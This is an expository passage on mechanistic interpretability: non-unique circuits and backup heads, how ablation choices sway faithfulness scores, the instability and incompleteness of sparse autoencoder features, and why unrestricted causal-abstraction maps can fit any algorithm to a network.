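The theorem makes strong assumptions. Edge effects must add up almost linearly, which is only approximately true of real transformers, and the theorem leaves out the rescaling steps. K also grows exponentially with the number of prompts, at least doubling with each additional score. The proof counts one removable edge per head and MLP, so a network the size of GPT-2 small has 156 such edges and at most 2^156 circuits. With 156 scores, the proof therefore no longer guarantees a match. A graph with more edges raises this limit but does not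 remove it.

A match also shows only that two circuits agree with each other. Their agreement with the network follows from a separate assumption that the network scores its answer higher than any other by some margin γ and that every circuit under consideration shifts each score by less than half of γ, which amounts to assuming that the circuits are faithful. The theorem makes it plausible that big networks contain many equivalent circuits, but the evidence that GPT-2 has them comes from the experiments.

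### Backup heads

Researchers have known since 2022 that transformers have backup components. In their work on indirect object identification (IOI), Wang and colleagues identified three "name mover" heads that help write the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that deleting all three changes the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight other heads take over. Deleting the three together with these backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects would predict. This kind of compensation is generally called self-repair, and McGrath and colleagues, who described a similar case in other layers in 2023, called it the Hydra effect.

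Self-repair makes the usual tests misleading, because a head can be important even though deleting it changes little. Backups are even harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component on every measurement taken on that component alone in the intact network. Their method deletes each candidate twice, once with the main heads in place and once with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much more damage the second deletion does. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it identified the eight known backups with a score of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact network. The score fell to 0.40 when they first removed three other heads instead, chosen to do similar damage, so the eight heads are backups for the three main heads in particular.

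Chen and colleagues argue that backup heads cannot explain their results, because those heads are mostly inactive until something disables the main ones, while the rival circuits they report are all active when the model runs normally. They regard redundancy as a normal feature of the network, which ablation reveals but does not cause.

The paper's own results make this claim hard to accept in full. Removing circuit A from GPT-2 and keeping everything else reduced accuracy to 46.2 percent, even though 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges remained. B scores 100 percent when it runs alone, yet most of B, together with the rest of the network, did no better than guessing. Perhaps the 96 edges that A and B share are essential, or perhaps the remaining edges interfere once A is gone. In either case, A and B are not two complete mechanisms running side by side. The fall in accuracy also doesn't show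 that the model was using all of A. Deleting just two of the three core edges has a larger effect, so removing a circuit that contains those two could lower accuracy this much whatever its other thousand edges do.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested every subset of a small, fixed group of neurons instead of searching for a circuit. He used models from three families, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and questions that require two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", for example, the model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and, for each of their 4,096 subsets, replaced the neurons' values with the ones they take when the model is asked only who the main character is. In the Lion King example, he counted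 the answer as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

Changing all 12 neurons flipped the answer on 28 of the 32 question-and-model pairs he tested, while changing 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. Fewer than 12 were usually enough. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer alone.

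These alternatives were more common when the model was unsure of its answer. Yavuz measured confidence by the gap between the scores of the two names. When the gap was below 4, 13 of 15 cases had two separate subsets that worked, against 4 of 13 when it was 4 or more. He calls the finding exploratory, because he chose the cut-off after looking at the Qwen results and different questions have different gaps. The pattern is also to be expected, because the neurons' effects roughly add up. When the gap is small, a few neurons are enough to close it, and two such groups can easily have no neurons in common. The subsets may then be different selections from the same pool of neurons with small effects, rather than separate mechanisms.

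The study covers only subsets of 12 neurons that he had already selected, so there may be alternatives outside them. He identified the separate subsets by the model's scores and did not check that each makes the model write the other name. A subset that can push the model toward "Simba" also does not explain how the model normally gets to "Scar".

### Does a circuit that works alone describe the whole network?

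In an earlier experiment, Yavuz found that whether a group of neurons appears to matter can depend on the ablation method. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because their activations hardly changed from question to question. The model needed a nearly constant signal from these neurons, which zeroing removed, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about the specific answer, such as Paris. On the two-step questions, however, the two methods did about equal damage when applied to the neurons he had selected by zero ablation.

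Scores for whole circuits are just as sensitive to how the test is run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. In the original test, the circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's logit gap between the right and wrong names. Ablating edges instead of whole components gave a typical score well over 100 percent, and resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Some combinations of choices produced scores below zero, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that accuracy can rise by up to 85 percentage points if the test keeps all the outgoing edges of every component in the circuit, including edges the search rejected.

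Miller and colleagues explain some of this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. The program calculates the proportion of x's among the characters so far. It uses the information on one edge only for the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling preserves the positions, so the edge looks unnecessary, but zero ablation removes them, so the edge looks essential. Both results are correct, and the same difference arises on IOI. Zero ablation tests for everything the model needs to name someone, including the part that recognizes that a name should come next. Mean ablation leaves that part's contribution intact and tests only for the parts that choose between the names.

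Chen and colleagues required their main circuits to work with everything else set to zero, a state the network is never in when it processes text. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends ablations that put a network in unusual states because they should hurt performance much more often than they help, so a circuit that passes anyway deserves credit. This argument is reasonable for a circuit that a person proposed in advance, but weaker for one that an optimizer picked from 32,500 edges, because the optimizer favors the cases where ablation helps. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a possible example in language models. Some sets of heads scored well when they ran alone, but deleting them from the full model did much less damage than deleting the circuit. According to the paper, high scores under zero ablation can come from redundancy or from removing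 other heads that interfere.

A circuit that has to match more of the network's behavior has fewer alternatives. Chen and colleagues also tried Edge Pruning, another method that trains switches, which fills in deleted edges with values from other prompts. When training rewarded only the right name, the two least similar IOI circuits shared 6.4 percent of their combined edges. When it rewarded matching the network's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair shared 34 percent, which is still far from a single circuit. Chen and colleagues suggest that the second objective keeps edges that have nothing to do with the task, which makes the search look more stable than it is. That may be part of the reason, but a circuit that only has to reproduce the choice between two names also has much less to account for.

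The three-edge circuit, run alone, chooses the right name in 87 percent of IOI cases, perhaps by detecting which name occurs twice. But the full network is almost perfect even with one of the three edges cut, so it must have some other way of getting the answer. As with the XOR circuits, success in isolation does not show that the full network relies on this part. The circuit is therefore not enough to conclude that GPT-2 knows who gets the flowers only in the sense that it detects a repeated name.

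## Is there one correct list of the features a network represents?

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter for a behavior, but not what the activations in those parts represent. A single neuron usually helps represent several features, so many researchers look for directions in the activations instead, and assume that each feature has its own direction. Under this assumption, a network would represent the past tense by adding a particular list of numbers to its activations. An activation in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers, so at most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another. A network can still represent many thousands of features if their directions overlap slightly and only a few features are active at a time. Researchers call this superposition.

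Someone who recovered all of these directions would have a list of what the network represents. They could then check whether the list for the vault's predictor includes the diamond's position. Researchers usually make such lists with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has a fixed direction d and, on any given input, a strength f that is usually zero. For an activation x, the SAE's reconstruction is

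x̂ = b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + fm·dm

where b is a fixed offset and m is the dictionary size. One half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the strengths. It multiplies x by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero. The other half, the decoder, stores the directions and adds them up. Training adjusts both halves to reduce

loss = (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (f1 + f2 + … + fm)

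The first term rewards accuracy. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many latents at once, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up to use fewer. A newer design called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. Many designs also add a term to revive latents that have stopped activating.

People choose the dictionary size and sparsity of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the loss doesn't determine which size they should choose. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents and an average of 35 to 44 latents active at a time. The mean squared error fell with every increase in size, from 2.72 to 1.14.

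To find out what a latent stands for, researchers read the passages on which it is most active, or have a language model read them and write a label. Many latents have a recognizable meaning, although nobody specified one in training. This encouraged the idea that SAEs were uncovering features already in the network, and in 2023 Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might find a network's "true features". *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) quotes an earlier ambition to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might make it possible to check that a model will never lie. That check requires a complete list, because finding no active latent for deception proves little if the dictionary might lack one.

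Leask and colleagues call a list of features canonical if it is unique (there is no alternative list), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no entry breaks down into smaller ones). Researchers have since tested all three properties.

### Splitting and absorption

A small dictionary may have one latent that activates on mathematical text of any kind, while a larger dictionary for the same activations may have separate latents for algebra and geometry. This is called feature splitting. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, a blog post by Bart, Michael and Patrick, gives an example from GPT-2 small. A single latent for the word "talk" in a dictionary of 24,576 latents becomes seven in a dictionary of 49,152, including one for "talk" as a noun and one for phrases such as "let's talk about".

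Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found one latent for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a small l, and anyone who wants a single feature for "begins with L" can combine the two. But if a latent for punctuation marks splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, there may be no latent left for punctuation in general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the general category may be the one the network uses.

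A worse problem is feature absorption, in which a general latent remains but doesn't activate on some of its cases because a more specific latent activates instead. Chanin and colleagues studied this in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using published SAEs and the task of naming a word's first letter. One latent seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.81. It activated on most words starting with S but not on "short", which the model can spell. A latent for variants of "short" activated instead.

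To see whether this second latent also carried the first-letter information, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations directly, and took the direction it used to recognize words starting with S. The "short" latent pointed in that direction only about a fifth as much as the main S latent did, but on "short" it was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount in that direction. Removing it hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. Removing only the part of the latent that did not lie along the probe's direction had no significant effect.

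This happens because the loss penalizes the total strength of the active latents. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the word "short" needs one unit of each. Two separate latents would reconstruct it at a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions would give the same reconstruction at a penalty of √2, about 1.41. The SAE therefore gets a lower loss by building "starts with S" into the "short" latent and keeping the general latent inactive on that word.

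Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then allowed feature 1 to occur only when feature 0 did. The latent for feature 0 stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed in the combined direction of features 0 and 1. The other two latents were unaffected.

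They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not remove it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, describes the typical result as a latent that activates on 95 percent of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5 percent. Someone who labeled this latent from a sample of its activations would probably choose a label that is wrong in a few cases, and would have no easy way to find out which.

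### Are the lists complete, and are their entries atomic?

Leask and colleagues test completeness by moving latents between dictionaries, a technique they call stitching. They add one latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent is novel, because it carries information the smaller dictionary missed. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented the same information, which is now counted twice. In that case they replace the counterparts in the smaller dictionary with the new latent.

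Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent in a larger GPT-2 dictionary as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7, a cut-off that roughly separated the latents that helped from those that hurt. Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel relative to the dictionary of 768. One of these represents the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary also made larger errors on the inputs where this latent is active.

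The count of 657 depends on the cut-off, and they chose 0.4 instead for two Gemma 2 dictionaries. Reconstruction error gives firmer evidence. As they went from 768 latents to 12,288 in four steps, adding the novel latents reduced the error on average at every step, so each dictionary lacked something the next one had. The largest dictionary, with 98,304 latents, still did better than the one half its size, so there is no reason to think it was complete either.

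To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE had 2,304 latents of its own, which they call meta-latents, and reconstructed each direction from about four of them. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

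The decomposition is incomplete, because the meta-latents account for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. The meta-latents aren't the true atoms either. Bart and colleagues would not be surprised if they were no more atomic than the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same size, and many do resemble latents from a dictionary of 3,072. The researchers conclude, more modestly, that "Einstein" is a reasonable unit for some purposes and "German" for others.

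Editing either latents or meta-latents can change GPT-2's output. In the large dictionary, Tokyo and Paris each have their own latent, so swapping one for the other replaces the whole city. Bart and colleagues report a combination of meta-latents that made GPT-2 favor French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency while still placing the city in Japan. The test was informal and covered only a few facts about three cities, but it suggests that meta-latents pick out parts of the representation that can vary separately.

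Leask and colleagues illustrate why dictionary size matters with a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can cover them with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The sparsity term favors the nine combined latents, although the six are more basic. Choosing a dictionary size therefore means choosing how finely to divide the features, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. Others would pick the size that gives the shortest total description, which is one way of preferring simple explanations.

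### The same data and a different random start

Even with a fixed dictionary size, the list depends on chance. Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Because the order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

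Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the same MLP in Meta's Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30 percent of their latents. For SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, the share was 42 percent. Comparing more runs turned up matches for more latents, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical Pythia SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap fell when SAEs had more latents or allowed more of them to be active at once, and rose with longer training.

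Many of the unmatched latents aren't noise. One Pythia latent responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicts its activity well. Its closest available match in the other SAE responds to small groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way, but that the model does not necessarily use those divisions itself.

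Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked how much the unmatched latents matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent in one run reappeared in the others. About 52 percent were stable, returning in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, returning in at most 5 percent. Stability looks much higher here than in Paulo and Belrose's results, partly because the dictionaries are smaller and a match only has to hold for the decoder.

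They then deleted latents and measured the effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's next-token predictions. They deleted four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often. Deleting the unstable latents still barely affected either measure, while deleting the stable ones did much more harm. The unstable latents also responded to more superficial patterns. Automatic labels mentioned a substring for 39 percent of them, compared with 11 percent of the stable ones.

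So the part of the list that varies accounts for little of the signal on average. But the average may be the wrong measure for checking whether a predictor has detected that a thief swapped the diamond, since a latent for tampering would hardly ever be active. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found that matched latents in SAEs for Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.96 in the most frequently active group and 0.51 in the rarest. The dictionaries are least reproducible for rare features, including many that a safety check would look for.

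Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that the unstable latents are different descriptions of the same thing. Earlier research found that GPT-2's activations for the names of the weekdays form a circle. Any two non-parallel directions in the circle's plane can serve as its axes, just as you can reach a place on a map by going north and east or by going northeast and northwest. One SAE may learn one pair of directions and the next SAE another. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 nearly every time, but a typical latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

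The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. A classifier trained to tell one run's unstable directions from its other directions worked about as well on other runs, with an F1 score of roughly 0.7, so the unstable latents tend to fall in the same region each time. But by the paper's measure, that region takes up 59 to 65 percent of the dimensions, and any two regions that large must overlap considerably. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't show that every unstable latent arises in this way.

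They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Far fewer features were stable across seeds, but automatic labels could still score well. A convincing label is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned a feature, and reappearance across seeds is better evidence.

### When is a sparse dictionary unique?

Mathematicians studied this question long before anyone applied it to language models. Suppose the dictionary is fixed and each activation may use at most k latents. If two different sets of strengths gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave at most 2k directions that some weighting adds up to zero. To rule this out, no such set of 2k directions may exist. The spark of a dictionary is the size of the smallest set of its directions that some non-zero weighting adds up to zero, and the condition is

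spark > 2k

The spark condition can fail for a dictionary that contains "blue", "square" and "blue square". If the third direction is the sum of the other two, adjusted for length, the three are linearly dependent and the spark is at most 3. With k = 2, a blue square then has two correct descriptions, one using a single latent and one using two. The condition is also hard to check. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that no known method computes the spark efficiently for large dictionaries.

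For the dictionary itself to be unique, more has to hold. Song and colleagues adapt an older theorem about two dictionaries that both meet the spark condition and both reproduce the same data exactly with at most k latents per example. If the data are varied enough, the two dictionaries are identical except for the order and scale of their entries. The theorem guarantees this for a specially chosen set of

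k × C(m, k)²

examples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of m. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the formula gives more than 10^360 examples. Fewer may be enough in practice. In a test with 16 true features and 3 active at a time, the formula asks for about 940,000 examples, but Song and colleagues used 50,000, and TopK dictionaries recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97.

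Song and colleagues suggest that TopK training pushes towards these conditions, but it guarantees only one of them, the limit of k active latents. Reconstruction is not exact. The TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained explained 89 percent of the variance in GPT-2's activations, so many dictionaries could fit equally well and be wrong in different ways. The dictionary may also be the wrong size. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features, its latents matched the true ones closely, at 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because each run could use its spare latents differently. With 80 latents for 800 features, both figures were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60.

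Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out further gaps between the theory and what SAEs do. Strengths in a standard SAE can't be negative, so the dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions. The classical results allow negative strengths, and under them two exactly opposite directions would reduce the spark to 2. Nobody has established whether trained dictionaries otherwise meet the conditions of those results. Even with a good dictionary, the encoder, which does little more than one matrix multiplication, may be too simple to find the best strengths.

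Their most important result for anyone reading an SAE is that a stable dictionary does not guarantee that the same latents will be active on a given input. They prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well but activate different latents for the same input. In practice, two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M had fairly similar dictionaries, with an average similarity of 0.81, but only about 40 percent of the latents active in either SAE on a given token were active in both.

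### Attempts to make the list stable

Several groups have tried to get the same dictionary out of every run. Song and colleagues showed that the choice of design matters, and reached an average similarity of 0.80 with TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. They had picked the training settings that gave the highest consistency, and an average similarity of 0.80 does not mean that 80 percent of latents are shared. Gerasimov and colleagues compared designs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents:

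| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty, as in the loss above | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several sparsity levels) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

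The older design with a penalty is the most stable and the least accurate. Training a TopK SAE for longer reduced the unstable share to about 8 percent, where it leveled off.

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights. In TopK SAEs for another small Pythia model, the share of active latents that passed the strict test across three seeds rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. The penalty also left about 90 percent of the latents inactive. At one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 remained active, and 35 percent of 1,699 is about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from shrinking the dictionary to a suitable size. They also mention a method that repeatedly retrains an SAE, keeping the latents that contribute most to the model's predictions. It settled on a core of 197 latents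 out of about 65,000. Such a core may be reproducible, but 197 features can hardly be everything a language model represents.

Nelson and colleagues changed the SAE to match the theory more closely. They allowed negative strengths, penalized overlap between latents that occur together, and used an encoder that refines its answer in several steps. On artificial data with 4,096 random directions, this SAE recovered nearly the same dictionary and the same active latents every time. On Pythia-160M, the version with all three changes had the lowest reconstruction error but was slightly less stable than a plain TopK SAE. Allowing negative strengths without the other changes worked best there, raising the overlap in active latents from 40 to 63 percent. They attribute the full version's lower stability to the difficulty of training it, though real activations may also lack the tidy structure of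 the artificial ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled latents from several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. This dictionary reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as a normal one, and most of its latents were stable. During the extra training, however, some latents drifted back to less reproducible directions, which suggests that unstable latents help with reconstruction.

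### Reading facts off the list

Suppose someone treats an SAE as the explanation of a network and says that the network represents something when the SAE has a latent for it. GPT-2 would then represent the phrase "make sure" if the SAE had 1,536 latents, but not if it had 768. Pythia would represent country names in Supreme Court citations if the SAE were trained with one random seed, but not with another. In each case, the network and its activations are the same, and only the SAE's list of features differs.

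Whether a network appears to register a fact on a particular occasion also depends on which features we look at. In Gemma, the latent for "starts with S" did not activate on "short", so a person reading the latents would conclude that the model had not registered the word's first letter. But the model can name the letter, and the probe experiment showed that it was using the direction for S at the time.

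That experiment also shows that a particular question can have a stable answer even when the list of features is unstable. Chanin and colleagues already knew they were looking for words that start with S. They found the direction without relying on a latent's label and tested whether removing it changed the model's answers, so the result did not depend on how an SAE divided that direction between its latents. On this task, the probe also did better than the best latent in every published dictionary they tried. Studies of other networks may reach similarly stable conclusions despite unstable latents. *PhysSAE* (2026), on networks that solve physics equations, reports that matched latents from different SAE seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35. Its measure of where causal effects are concentrated nevertheless stayed stable across separately trained networks.

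Someone with examples for training the probe could use the same method to check whether the vault's predictor represents the diamond's position. The method could not show that the predictor represents nothing else important, because that would take a complete list of its features, and no dictionary tested so far is known to be complete.

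## Can any algorithm be read into any network?

In the first-letter experiment, Chanin and colleagues chose a property and then looked for it in Gemma's activations. Researchers can do the same with a whole algorithm by writing down its intermediate values and searching a network for internal states that behave like them. Whether the search succeeds depends on which alignment maps they allow. Algorithm B fitted the three-unit XOR network only because p and q could both depend on h3. With no limits on the map, almost any search can succeed, so researchers learn very little about the network from a success.

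### What the definition requires

Most of this work builds on a definition from *Abstracting Causal Models*, a 2019 paper by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. The definition uses the alignment map τ to relate a detailed causal model, here a network, to a simpler one, here an algorithm. Every state of the algorithm must be the translation under τ of some state of the network.

The map τ also determines which interventions on the network correspond to which interventions on the algorithm. Suppose some neurons are set to chosen values. If τ maps the network states with those values to exactly the set of algorithm states in which certain variables have certain values, then setting those neurons corresponds to setting those variables. In the adding network, setting u to 6 and v to 4 corresponds to setting S to 5. The comparison leaves out network interventions that have no counterpart. The algorithm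 abstracts the network when corresponding interventions have corresponding effects. The strong version of the definition also requires every possible intervention on the algorithm to have a counterpart in the network.

A map can satisfy all this and still be so complicated that it explains nothing. Beckers and Halpern therefore also define constructive abstraction, in which each variable's value depends only on its own group of neurons and no neuron belongs to two groups. Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that any constructive abstraction combines three operations: ignoring some neurons, merging several neurons into one variable, and treating different values of a variable as the same.

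### Rotating the activations

Separate groups of neurons are a poor place to look if each neuron takes part in several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". It has two hidden units,

h1 = 0.94·p − 0.34·q

h2 = 0.34·p + 0.94·q

and its output is on when h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is just the input turned through 20 degrees.

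| p | q | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | off |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | off |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | on |

The proposed algorithm copies p into a variable V1 and q into a variable V2, then outputs "V1 and V2". We can align V1 with h1 and V2 with h2. If we run the network with only q on but set h1 to 0.60, its value when both inputs are on, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays off. The same swap in the algorithm turns V1 on while V2 is already on, so the output turns on. The network and the algorithm agree on all four inputs, but under this alignment the algorithm does not abstract the network.

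The interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is still high. As in the XOR tests, there are 16 possible swaps for each variable, and the outputs match on 30 of the 32, or about 94 percent. One failure is the swap above. The other copies h2 from the run with only q on into the run with both inputs on. That should change nothing, since q is on in both, but it turns the output off. Now turn the hidden layer back through 20 degrees, which gives the coordinates

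y1 = 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2

y2 = −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2

These equal p and q exactly. If we swap y1 or y2 instead of a single neuron, then convert the result back to h1 and h2, all 32 outputs match.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a larger network in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and their coauthors introduced, learns it. A researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, and starts with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations. For each training example, the program runs the network on a base input and a source input and rotates both sets of activations. It replaces the variable's coordinates in the base run with those from the source run, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. The correct answer is the algorithm's output after the same swap. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation so that the network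 gives this answer more often, while the network's weights stay fixed.

DAS reached 100 percent IIA on both tasks in the paper. In one, a small network takes four items w, x, y and z and outputs whether "w equals x" has the same truth value as "y equals z". The learned rotation found a variable for each equality. In the other, a language model classifies whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by one word. The algorithm's variable was whether one of the differing words implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". Geiger and colleagues found that this variable could be broken down into representations of the two words, whereas the equality variables could not be broken down into representations of the separate items. Despite the perfect score, the language model might therefore have represented only the two words at that point, without having computed whether one implies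 the other.

### Why unrestricted maps always succeed

A rotation is only one kind of invertible map, and nothing in the definition of abstraction rules out others. Once maps can bend and cut the space of activations in any way that someone can still undo, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that every algorithm for a task abstracts every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

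- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all texts, and of all digital images of a given size.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, there is some activation that makes the rest of the network give that answer.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
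- The network solves the task, so it gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

Only the last assumption requires the network to give the right answers, and it is why "any algorithm" means any algorithm with the right outputs. The other assumptions are mild. The researchers prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct. They concede that some language models may be unable to produce certain words whatever their activations, which would violate the third assumption, but cite evidence that this is rare.

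The theorem covers swaps that copy in values from runs on other inputs, including runs that themselves contained swaps. Only countably many activations can arise this way, but a layer's activations are real-valued, so uncountably many are possible, and the proof uses the ones that never arise.

We can give each activation that can arise in a layer its own code number, then build new coordinates for the layer so that each coordinate alone holds the whole code. We assign one coordinate to each of the algorithm's variables and keep at least one spare. To read a variable, we decode the number in its coordinate, work out which input produced it, and compute the variable from that input. This works for anything the algorithm derives from the input, even if the network never computes it.

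A swap puts the code of the source input into one coordinate and leaves the code of the base input in the others. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so whoever builds the map can choose which activation it stands for, and they choose one that makes the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer for the same swap. By the third assumption, such an activation exists, and any activation close enough to it also works. There are therefore uncountably many, enough to give every mixture its own. The spare coordinates still hold the base input's code, so the same construction can continue in the next layer.

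Two algorithms for XOR can predict different outputs when we copy one value from a run with both inputs off into a run with both on. If the value is "x and y" in algorithm A, the output should come on, because "x or y" is still true. If it is "x and not y" in algorithm B, the output should stay off. We can read A into a network that computes XOR by sending the mixed activation very close to the one that occurs when only x is on, and read B into it by sending the mixed activation close to the one for both inputs off. If we handle every other swap in the same way, both algorithms score 100 percent on the same network.

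The map now contains the algorithm's logic. Building the map requires knowing how the network responds to every activation and what the algorithm would answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The schema that defines knowledge by explanation therefore fails if an explanation has to pass no other test. One could read into the vault's predictor either an algorithm that tracks the diamond or one that tracks only the light reaching the camera, provided that both reproduce its forecasts.

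### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers know this problem from an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), where Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to rules. Suppose one goes through the states A, B, A, B, spending a minute in each. A rock's exact physical condition changes constantly, so we can call its conditions during the first and third minutes "A" and its conditions during the second and fourth "B". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B too. Putnam also argued that any object with the same inputs and outputs as an automaton implements that automaton. Sutter and colleagues prove something close to this for networks.

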